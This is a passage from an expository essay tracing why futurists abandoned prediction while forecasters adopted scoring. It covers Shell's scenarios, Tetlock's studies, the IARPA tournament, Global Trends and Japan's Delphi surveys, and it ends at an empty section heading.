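In the most famous scenario exercise in business, Wack's team used a probability estimate to discredit one of its own scenarios. Shell's exploration staff thought that each oil region had a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that the scenario's first miracle required of it, but that the chance of all of them doing so was tiny. (With only three regions, and independent chances, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.)

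In the 1973 scenarios, Wack's team now regarded the disruption itself as predetermined, but left open when it would come, how high the price would go and how everybody would react. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late, so that Shell could measure how much it would regret having prepared too early. Arab producers imposed their embargo in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

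That was a successful prediction with the wrong date. It was also less useful to the company than the legend suggests. Wack admits that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. BP had also foreseen, in a 1967 study, that OPEC, the producers' cartel, might restrict supply.

### Dangerous because they are often right

In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack turned this experience into an argument against forecasting. He thought that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, "and that is what makes them so dangerous". Most forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and most of the time it does. Managers learn to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail just when the business environment changes and whole strategies become obsolete.

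His evidence came partly from economics. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had tracked the best-known American economic forecasters since 1970, and found them successful for more than half of the period. They made large errors on four occasions, mostly around turning points in the economy. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

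The pattern is especially bad for an oil company because its investments last so long. Wack estimated that a new facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. A company could build refineries because a forecast had been right for four years in a row, and the forecast could then be wrong for most of the refineries' lives.

Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this. He wanted managers to accept uncertainty as a permanent feature of business and to change their understanding of how the world works. He later held that scenarios succeeded if they changed how decision-makers thought, whatever then happened to the price of oil. His position was a business version of Jungk's, and it also meant that nobody would judge the work by checking it against events.

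Jungk might have objected to how Shell used scenarios. The archives show that Shell used its early ones to alert British and American policymakers to the threat from OPEC. The scenarios also helped planners look for conflicting interests among the OPEC countries that the oil companies could exploit. Andersson argues that Shell used the scenarios to promote a future in which multinational companies still led the way. On this account, a large corporation was defining the future to suit itself, as the Mankind 2000 manifesto had warned, but with scenarios instead of predictions.

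As the method spread, people remembered Wack's conclusion better than his reasoning. His disciple Peter Schwartz took scenarios to the Global Business Network, a consultancy that he and Wack set up with others in the late 1980s to train the leaders of large companies. A *Harvard Business Review* (2013) article on Shell stated that the company's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Shell (2013), in its own forty-year history of the scenarios, describes Wack urging executives to give up the belief that oil supplies were infinite. Neither description is false, but Wack's Ganges example was about predicting what could be predicted.

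### Teaching the rule

Meanwhile, the University of Hawaii and the University of Houston both founded graduate programmes for futurists in the 1970s. Dator taught at Hawaii for decades, and his students learned what he half-jokingly named "Dator's Laws of the Future". The first is the rule against predicting "the future". According to Dator, futurists can instead study people's images of the future, which differ between groups, change with events and often guide what people do. Polak had said much the same in 1955.

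Dator's second law is that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. New technologies make new behaviour possible, and the behaviour looks obscene, stupid or like science fiction until people get used to it. He concluded that the future the public, or even professionals, consider most likely is often one of the least likely. A student who accepts this has little reason to collect experts' probabilities. Dator also said futurists must find evidence that makes a ridiculous idea plausible.

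Futurists have been slower to write down who belongs to their profession. Andy Hines, in *When Did It Start?*, reports that members of the Association of Professional Futurists could not agree on when their field began. He settles on 1945, the year Project RAND started. By his tests, futures work counts as a field but not yet as a profession. The association responded with a Foresight Competency Model, which Hines and three colleagues published in 2017. It names six skills, none of which requires a record of accurate forecasts: framing, scanning, futuring, visioning, designing and adapting. A 2006 handbook that Hines co-edited still called futuring "forecasting".

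European governments and research institutes changed their vocabulary in a similar way. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, treats forecasting as a precursor of foresight, which she distinguishes by its emphasis on debate, participation and long-term planning. She also reports that the scientific status of foresight remains highly contested, and that it is unclear whether to validate foresight by its purposes, outcomes or methods.

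UNESCO took the idea furthest from forecasting. Riel Miller, who led its work on "futures literacy" for many years, treated the ability to use the future as a skill that people can learn, like reading. In its workshops, participants describe the futures they expect and the futures they hope for, then work through an unfamiliar one to help them notice the assumptions behind the first two. The workshops do not aim to predict accurately what will happen.

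Organizations that publish scenarios now routinely state that they are not predictions. Shell says in the notice accompanying its 2025 energy scenarios that it does not intend them as forecasts, and the British government describes its 2026 AI scenarios as "not predictions." These disclaimers repeat what two generations of futurists have learned in class, though Shell's is also partly a legal precaution.

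### Wendell Bell objects

The most prominent futurist to reject the rule was Wendell Bell, a sociologist at Yale (no relation to Daniel Bell of the Commission on the Year 2000). In 1989 he and Jeffrey Olick published an article on the theory of knowledge that futures studies needed. Bell made his full case against the rule in *Foundations of Futures Studies* (1997), a two-volume work that became a standard textbook.

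Bell argued that futurists make predictions all the time, even when they deny it. Anyone who recommends a policy is predicting that it will have better consequences than the alternatives. A scenario planner who drops a story because they think it could not happen is also making a prediction. Bell thought futurists had to give reasons for these statements even if they called them forecasts, projections or images. He included the study of probable futures among the field's main tasks, along with the study of possible and preferable ones.

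Bell also addressed the worry that predictions can change their own outcomes. If an engineer warns a city that a bridge will collapse within a year, and the city repairs it so that it stands, the warning turns out false, but the engineer was right to give it. Bell distinguished "presumptively true" predictions, which the evidence supports at the time, from "terminally true" ones, which come to pass. Futurists could defend a prediction as presumptively true before anyone knew the outcome. He was therefore asking them to argue for their predictions, but not yet to score them.

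Bell's dissent caused no split. In a 2013 tribute to Dator, Bell fondly recalled watching him open a speech to a conference of Hawaii's judges, around 1991, by putting on rabbit ears and beating a tin drum. Dator ends the summary of his laws with a short list of basic sources, and the first book on it is Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies*.

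## How did scoring become the rule among forecasters?

While futurists were giving up prediction, American weather forecasters were giving a probability of rain every day and could check it against a rain gauge. A psychologist later asked political experts for probabilities and compared them with what happened, and an American intelligence agency then paid for the largest test of this kind.

### Weather forecasters go first

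Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where a group had been using his score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts by the time he published it in 1950. Some people complained, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment, since the scores showed how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

The score also gave forecasters a baseline to beat, the score they would get by always forecasting the usual frequency of rain. In Brier's example of ten actual forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the real forecaster did better, at about 0.10 (both figures are half of Brier's, to fit the 0-to-1 scale). Later researchers also compared experts with simple rules like this, and political experts did poorly.

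In 1965 the weather service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1973) report in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that forecasters and the public both resisted at first. Even forecasters did not always agree on what the number meant, and many of the almost 700 whom Murphy and Winkler surveyed used their own definitions. In St. Louis, the two researchers asked 14 forecasters for the chance of rain at particular points and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Rain anywhere can't be less likely than rain at one of the points, yet on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave it a lower probability.

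In Denver, two experienced forecasters gave a range for the next day's high or low temperature that they thought had a 50% chance of being right, and a wider one with a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the narrow range contained the temperature 45% of the time and the wide one 73% of the time, close to the chances they had given. Two of their colleagues instead gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, and were overconfident. They gave the 5-degree range a 60% chance on average, but it contained the temperature 46% of the time. With only two people using each method, Murphy and Winkler could not tell whether the method or the forecasters made the difference.

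Murphy and Winkler did not test whether daily feedback produced the good results, and they listed feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments. The Denver forecasters did not normally attach probabilities to temperatures. But field studies in the 1980s found that weather forecasters became better calibrated when someone showed them their calibration. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list bridge players and racecourse bookmakers alongside meteorologists as experts who are well calibrated in their own fields, and link this kind of success to regular, clear feedback.

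The weather service kept publishing probabilities, which gave later researchers a large record to check. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected almost 13 million rain forecasts from the service and two private companies. In the cooler months, the service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20%, and it rained 22% of the time. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 17%, and it still rained 22% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the service's website, which usually left out chances of 10% or less, because the researchers counted missing numbers as zero.

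### Tetlock scores the experts

Political experts had nothing like this record. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking them for forecasts that he could score, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. An article in the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton magazine by Tetlock and Gardner gives the totals as 284 experts and 28,000 predictions. (Some accounts give about 82,000, which is roughly the number one gets by counting three possible outcomes for each prediction.)

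For each question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or somewhere in between. Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules that predicted more of the same, and with chance, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee and which treats the three outcomes as equally likely.

The average expert did only slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the rules, according to Cato Unbound. The experts may still have known something, because a probability score also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others. On Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so that lower is better, she scores 0.06 when her favourite happens and 1.46 when it does not, while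 the chimpanzee scores 0.67 every time. She has to be right 57% of the time to match the chimpanzee. An expert who picked the right outcome half the time would do much better than chance, which is right a third of the time, but would still get a worse score than the chimpanzee.

Tetlock found that the experts fell roughly into two groups, which he named after an old line of Greek poetry about the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs saw events through one large idea, such as globalisation or the free market, while foxes borrowed from several schools of thought. The hedgehogs did worse than chance. The foxes beat chance and sometimes the extrapolation rules, though not by much. The experts most prominent in the media were the least accurate, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and forecasts five years ahead were close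 to chance.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, thinks it is unfair to compare experts with a chimpanzee guessing at random. Every option on Tetlock's list was sensible, so random guessing could never produce an absurd forecast such as growth of a million per cent. A group of Berkeley undergraduates did very badly on the same kind of question, so expertise did count for something. Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake, and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Simple extrapolation is a fair comparison, though, and the experts still lost to it. Tetlock's study could not show whether people would do better if they were trying to win.

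### Why the agencies paid for a tournament

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a reform act that required American intelligence agencies to check, among other things, whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly. By then it was also clear that the agencies had been wrong about Iraq. In a 2002 estimate they had written "we assess" that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, including sarin, and "we judge" that its biological programme was active. From these verbs, a reader could learn little more than that the analysts thought the claims were probably true. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock thinks the conclusion was reasonable on the evidence but the analysts were too certain of it. Had they expressed less certainty, the case might not have met the threshold for going to war.

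The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, was founded in 2006. In 2010 it decided to sponsor a tournament in which research teams would compete to find the best way to produce the forecasts that analysts make. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015.

About 500 questions came from people in the intelligence community, which kept the researchers from choosing easy ones to make their forecasters look good or impossible ones to make them look bad. Examples include whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date and whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each question had to be precise enough for someone to judge the answer afterwards, and most were about the next few months.

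Forecasters entered a probability on a website and could revise it until the question closed. The Good Judgment Project, a team Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, scored accuracy over time, so forecasters gained little by waiting until the answer was obvious. Someone who said 50% for ninety days and a correct 99% on the last day would average 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 for staying at 50% throughout.

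IARPA measured the teams against the plain average of a crowd's forecasts. It considered a 20% improvement ambitious for the first year and wanted 50% by the fourth. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the Good Judgment Project beat the fourth-year target in the first year and in every later year.

### How the Good Judgment Project won

The Good Judgment Project recruited several thousand volunteers through professional societies and popular blogs. It paid everyone the same, however accurate they were, so they competed for reputation. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams.

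A person can reach the top 2% by luck, but lucky people should fall back towards the average the following year. The superforecasters stayed ahead on a second set of questions, a test RAND's successful students never had. This is good evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of how much of that skill they brought with them, because they now also had excellent teammates. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecaster teams shared more information than ordinary teams and examined their successes and failures in more depth. As individuals, superforecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, attempted more questions and updated their forecasts more often.

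The project randomly assigned other volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some an hour of online training. The training covered common biases and the use of base rates, meaning how often similar events happen. To estimate the chance that a certain president will fall within six months, a forecaster would start with how often presidents fall in any six months, then adjust for this one. According to Tetlock, the training improved accuracy by about 10% over the following year. Across the whole tournament, untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.189, trained teams 0.136, and superforecasters 0.093, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to whatever then happened.

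Tetlock illustrates what good forecasters did differently with a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people read the question as asking whether Israel had killed him, answered no and shut down the discussion. The best superforecasters listed the many ways polonium could have got there, of which assassination by Israel was only one, and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find polonium.

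The last ingredient was an algorithm for combining the forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average closer to 0 or 1, which Tetlock calls extremizing. It did this because people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at even odds, and each then learns something different that moves her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, somebody who knew both would multiply the odds and reach 16 to 1, or 94%, while the plain average would stay at 80%. In Arc Digital's examples, the algorithm moved forecasts from 80% to 95% and from 30% to 15%, which is very close to what squaring the odds would give.

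If both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The project therefore mostly left superforecasters' averages alone, because the superforecasters had already pooled what they knew. For everyone else, the algorithm often made the crowd's forecasts almost as accurate as the superforecasters'.

Arc Digital reports that the project beat the other research teams by a third or more. Tetlock blames poor management of the other teams and doubts that their researchers were worse. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. Tetlock showed that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead. But he admitted that the tournament had not shown they could beat large financial markets,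 where people stake real money.

### Do exact numbers help?

The tournament produced enough forecasts to settle an old argument about whether analysts should state probabilities in numbers or words. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Many analysts still preferred words. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook is widely used in intelligence studies, thought that an analyst who moves from 60% to 70% is only reporting a stronger gut feeling.

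Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested the charge of false precision in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project had made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range a vaguer expression would cover, then scored it again. "We assess", for example, separates what is probably true from what is probably false, so they changed every forecast above 50% to 75% and every one below to 25%. If the original numbers were falsely precise, rounding them should not have worsened the scores, and might have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

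It did harm. These are the average increases in the Brier score, where an increase means lost accuracy:

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official phrases with set ranges | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| "We assess" (two ranges) | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The large percentage losses for superforecasters come from small changes in score. A correct forecast of 95% has a penalty of 0.0025, and rounding it to "high confidence", or 83%, raises the penalty to 0.028, which is eleven times as much but still small. Superforecasters' median losses were lower, at 55% for confidence levels and 142% for "we assess".

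In the scale that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, each phrase covers a range of probabilities, such as 45% to 55% for "even chance". Using these phrases instead of exact percentages reduced accuracy very little for ordinary forecasters, and much only for the best ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having about seven categories with agreed numerical limits. Even when people could choose finer percentages, about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

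The test also favored verbal forecasts, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers would know which range a phrase stood for. Kennedy did not know, and people tend to read "a good chance" of cancer as more likely than "a good chance" of rain.

How much a person gained from precision depended on training, effort and forecasting skill, but hardly at all on education or skill with numbers. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before a question closed. The result held for the shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but Friedman and colleagues make no claim about forecasts several years ahead, the range in which most futurists work.

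### Platforms, governments and machines

Scored forecasting has since spread beyond research projects. Metaculus, a public website that opened in 2015, lets anyone forecast the probability of events in politics, science and technology, and publishes the combined forecast. Some of its questions will stay open for decades, so nobody can score many of its forecasts yet.

The British government started an internal tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff forecast anonymously from public information, on 30 to 40 questions at a time, and the site ranks them by accuracy. When Arc Digital described it, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 people forecast regularly, but the average was about eight forecasts each, too few to separate skill from luck for most participants. The government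 does not publish the results. Arc Digital also reported that American intelligence agencies, which had inspired the British tournament, no longer ran one.

In Canada, David Mandel, a psychologist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, scored about 1,500 forecasts that intelligence analysts had already made in their reports. Friedman and colleagues call the calibration surprisingly good. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, the opposite of what critics of numerical forecasts had feared.

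In 2016 Tetlock and Gardner found it hard to imagine that AI would soon match superforecasters. They had asked David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, about two questions. Watson could probably identify which two Russian leaders had swapped jobs in the past five years, but Ferrucci thought it would be "massively difficult" to rebuild the system to predict whether they would swap again in the next five.

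Language models can now answer both kinds of question. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, launched the ForecastBench test. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the models' training data. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best model forecast better than the typical member of the public but worse than the superforecasters, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The adjustment matters because the superforecasters had answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. If the trend continued, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the reported gap is probably out of date.

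## What in their clients and careers pushed the two professions apart?

Tournament questions resolve within months, so a tournament can show its value within a year or two. Futurists mostly sell a different product, to clients who want it for different reasons, and build their reputations in other ways. Any of these differences might explain why only one profession scores its predictions, and a few cases where the two kinds of work overlap help to decide among these explanations.

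### What the client buys

The Institute for the Future, where Helmer and Gordon went after RAND, published an early defence of the futurists' position in *Forecasting: From Conjectural Art Toward Science*. It argues that futures forecasting has a different purpose from scientific prediction but is no less rigorous. A scientist wants to test a model of the world, and so removes or controls anything that could spoil the test, whereas a futures researcher wants to suggest a model good enough to make decisions with.

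By that standard, which is close to Wack's at Shell, a workshop succeeds if the client makes better decisions afterwards, though someone would still have to check whether they did.

The sponsors of scored forecasting wanted probabilities. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, described policymaking as placing complicated bets and said that he would like to know the odds. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) counts a dozen forecasting projects that two American research agencies started between 2008 and 2018, including the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. It contrasts these with a war game about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities, which the US Naval War College held in September 2019, a few months before the coronavirus appeared. The players learned which decisions would matter, but not how likely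 an epidemic was. War games do leave that out, but these players were working out how to respond to an outbreak, and a forecast of, say, a 3% chance that year would not have helped them do it.

Tournament forecasters also get their scores sooner, usually within months. A consultant who runs a workshop on 2045 will have been paid, and may well have retired, before anyone can check what the participants expected. That check would come too late to help a client decide whom to hire next year.

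### Reputations and rivals

Tetlock and Gardner compare Bill Flack, a retired hydrologist in Nebraska, with Thomas Friedman, a Pulitzer Prize-winning *New York Times* columnist. Flack answered a very large number of questions in the tournament, so they know how accurate his forecasts were. Nobody can reconstruct how accurate Friedman has been, though he has written about the future for decades. Television producers prefer guests with one bold story to guests who weigh several, so being accurate does little for a career in the media. Tetlock's team did find Friedman good at asking questions, and turned some of his into tournament questions.

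Friedman would have little reason to enter a forecasting tournament. Everybody would expect him to win, so he could at best meet expectations, and an unknown hydrologist like Flack might well beat him. Flack had no reputation as a forecaster to lose. Scores therefore appeal most to newcomers, and a well-known futurist with a full diary of speaking engagements would have as little reason to enter as Friedman.

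Professions also define themselves against their rivals. Scientists describe science in whatever way best separates it from their current competitor, a practice the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called boundary-work. His main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who gave two descriptions of science, neither of them false, depending on his opponent. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observed facts when he argued against the clergy, and that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he argued against engineers, who claimed the credit for practical inventions.

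Futurists have had to distinguish themselves from two rivals: fortune-tellers, and the planners and economic forecasters who do predict and have larger staffs and better data. Saying "we don't predict" is a quick way to do both. Dator makes both distinctions when he denies that anyone can predict "the future" and also denies that anyone's guess is as good as another's.

According to *When Did It Start?*, futurists still have to explain to clients what they do, and they face "often-uneasy questions" about it. In 2002 the futurist Michael Marien, who doubted that a futures field existed, asked those who believed it did to say who was in it, who was not, and why. Hines replies that members of the two main associations must qualify to join, but admits that many futurists belong to neither.

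Tournament forecasters set themselves apart from pundits and experts who say that something "could" happen. Scoring helps them do this because a pundit who has never given a probability has no score to show. Gieryn's idea of boundary-work fits both professions, but that may be weak evidence for it, since almost any rule a profession adopts will distinguish it from somebody.

### Do suspicious outsiders produce numbers?

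The historian Theodore Porter offers a more testable idea in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), that professionals adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. In the 1850s British actuaries, who were secure and respected, told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams against railways, power companies and rival agencies, developed ever more detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. The rules left its engineers less discretion, which made their decisions easier to defend.

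After the attacks of 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, American intelligence agencies were in a position like that of the Corps of Engineers. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) made a proposal that rested on nearly the same argument as Porter's. Politicians blame the agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, and the agencies respond with symbolic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers wanted both political parties to agree on measures of accuracy open enough to convince rival politicians that nobody had slanted the estimates. Futurists have never faced a hostile legislature as the agencies have, because their clients choose to hire them and can stop.

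Porter can therefore explain why an intelligence agency paid for the tournament, but he explains what happened next less well. From 2010 the agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. A price of 60% of the payout implied about a 60% chance that the event would happen. Around 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports.

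Hardly anyone used them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, put the number of finished reports that cited the two projects at about two a year. They interviewed 25 officials and sorted their answers:

| Obstacle | Share of officials who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
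| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

One official thought that middle managers would fear a system that recorded where they had been wrong. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's. Ciocca and colleagues, who advocate scoring, openly list exposing sham experts among its benefits. Another official questioned the usefulness of the forecasts rather than their effect on careers, doubting that most big decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

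The percentages are rough because Samotin and colleagues found many of their interviewees through forecasting projects and took the reasons from answers to a question about how to make future projects last. Even so, the outsiders who distrusted the agencies evidently never insisted on scores. Officials told the interviewers that analysts would have behaved differently if one senior reader had asked for the crowd's forecast.

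### Global Trends, the unscored neighbour

The National Intelligence Council, the American intelligence agencies' centre for long-term analysis, is the best place to compare the two approaches because it used both. It took charge of the prediction market for a time, then handed it back to the research agency that had started it. From 1997 it also published a *Global Trends* report every four years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. According to the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, the council timed the reports for presidential election years because it wrote them for the incoming administration. For the 2012 edition, subtitled *Alternative Worlds*, it held conferences and workshops and consulted experts in almost 20 foreign countries.

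The reports are recognisably futurists' work, but they also contained predictions. In 1997 the council correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, and in 2012 it predicted that no country would dominate the world by 2030. An early report discussed attacks on American facilities abroad but not on American soil, and The Washington Times (2012) counted the attacks of 11 September 2001 among the council's misses. Because the predictions had no probabilities attached, nobody can say how much credit the council deserves for the Saddam prediction or how much blame for missing the attacks.

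Michael Horowitz, who had joined the Good Judgment Project's team, and Tetlock criticised the reports in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In the extract reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they asked for "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" and suggested that even a small gain in accuracy could matter a good deal for national security. They also doubted that anybody could do much better than chance that far ahead. In a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, they said the way to find out was to record numerical estimates and score them over decades, which would take "extraordinary organizational patience".

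They recommended the experiment even to a reader who was 90% sure it would fail. If a government is about to spend $5 billion, a 10% chance of spending it 1% better is worth $5 million.

*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, questioned the last step of that calculation. Better forecasts are worth money only if someone acts on them, and the post raised doubts about whether policymakers got much from *Global Trends* at all. It also warned that numbers might give readers an unfounded sense of accuracy. Horowitz's comment to The Washington Times on the 2001 attacks is a little awkward for his side. He thought the council had noticed the trend in terrorism but lacked the imagination to see what it could lead to, and scenario planners would say they supply that imagination.

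The US government paid for both scored forecasts and the unscored *Global Trends* reports, and for a while the National Intelligence Council paid for both, so different clients alone cannot explain the split. The work also differed in its time horizon and readers. Tournament questions resolved while the people who had asked them were still in their jobs, but each *Global Trends* report looked beyond the term of the administration it was written for.

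The end of the series also counts against Porter, because powerful outsiders who distrusted the judgement of the group that wrote it closed the group without asking for numbers. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, decided to abolish the group. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes her letter to staff, which accused it of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work. Her office had also cancelled the 2025 report, saying that the draft broke professional standards to advance a political agenda. Former officials said instead that the report's warnings about climate change had become inconvenient, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

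A scoring record might not have protected it. Tetlock and Mellers hoped scoring would offer something like that protection, but the prediction market's funding ran out in 2020 despite its excellent record.

### Japan goes back to check

Japan checks forecasts that run 30 years, so a long horizon doesn't make checking impossible. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has run a two-round Delphi survey that asks experts when particular technologies will arrive. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149, with about 2,400 responses each. Since 1992, the organisers have checked forecasts from about 20 years earlier.

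Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains how the checking worked in the ninth survey. Twelve panels of experts rated each old topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised, and discussed why the failures had failed. About 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey about 20 years on:

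| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The falling share of complete successes may reflect a change in topics rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. Short-term topics made up about 24% of the first survey and under 2% of the fifth, so many fewer of the later topics had come due. Later surveys also had more topics about technologies coming into widespread use, which panels find hard to judge and often rate as partly realised.

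The checks were also looser than scoring because Yokoo's panels did not compare the forecast dates with the actual ones, as it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. Experts surveyed just before February 1997 expected livestock to be cloned from an ordinary body cell in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep that same February. The topic would count as realised even though the date was wrong by 18 years. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which hides the few experts who saw the breakthrough coming. Experts have also kept pushing back the forecast date for a way to stop cancers from spreading, from one survey to the next.

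The 70% figure also has no baseline. The organisers choose the topics, and a list of safe topics would score higher than a list of ambitious ones even with no better foresight. Japan's science policy institute reads the figure as a sign of some reliability, which seems about right because the figure could reflect easy questions as well as good judgement.

In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) reason that Japan's surveys need checking because they are a basic tool for planning government research. The survey also has a permanent institution behind it, and with each new edition someone is assigned to review the old ones. The Institute for Future Engineering reported in 2023 that a later check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, again found about 70% at least partly realised. This time staff first looked for press releases and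 news reports, then asked a network of experts about the unclear cases.

Most national surveys of this kind look less careful. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found faults in how organisers summarised the numbers between rounds and reported them at the end. Organisers seldom asked participants for their reasons, and handled those reasons poorly when they did. Belton and colleagues speculate that the causes are political, because sponsors have differing aims and need to show that many experts took part.

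That would support the client explanation, but the size of the surveys could also explain it. They average about 2,000 participants and run to as many as 450 items. With 2,000 participants and 450 items, the organisers would have to read and summarise 900,000 reasons if everyone answered everything. The sponsors' wish for wide participation may still be the root cause, since it makes the surveys so big.

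### What the cases leave standing

The best explanation for the split is that forecasts get a public record when an organisation outlasts the forecast period, has a use for the record and gives someone the job of keeping it. Short questions make this much easier. Futurists' clients usually buy one project at a time and rarely meet any of these conditions, while the National Intelligence Council seems to have lacked only a reader who wanted the record. Fear of being scored can't explain the split, because it is common to both sides. Intelligence analysts avoided scores much as famous pundits do, and scored forecasting grew up among volunteers who had little to lose. Differences in time horizon don't fully explain it either, since Japan checks forecasts that *Global Trends* would have left unchecked.

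This explanation is inferred from a few cases that differ in many other ways. The direct testimony about careers comes from intelligence officials, while the argument about futurists rests on what they sell and to whom. The timing also weakens any purely commercial explanation, because de Jouvenel, Jungk and the founders of the World Futures Studies Federation had rejected prediction for philosophical and political reasons by the early 1970s, before the market for paid foresight grew large. Clients and careers better explain why the rule against prediction lasted than how it began.

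If careers do keep the professions apart, people who share the same rewards should mix more. There is some sign of this among academics. The journal *Futures & Foresight Science*, founded in 2019, publishes Tetlock alongside scenario planners, according to its contents list on RePEc. Its contributors still disagree, however. In 2021 Alessandro Fergnani and Thomas Chermack published an article there criticising the field's resistance to scientific theory, and George Cairns, a founding editor of the journal, answered with a manifesto against "hegemony".

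## Are the futurists' objections to scoring sound?

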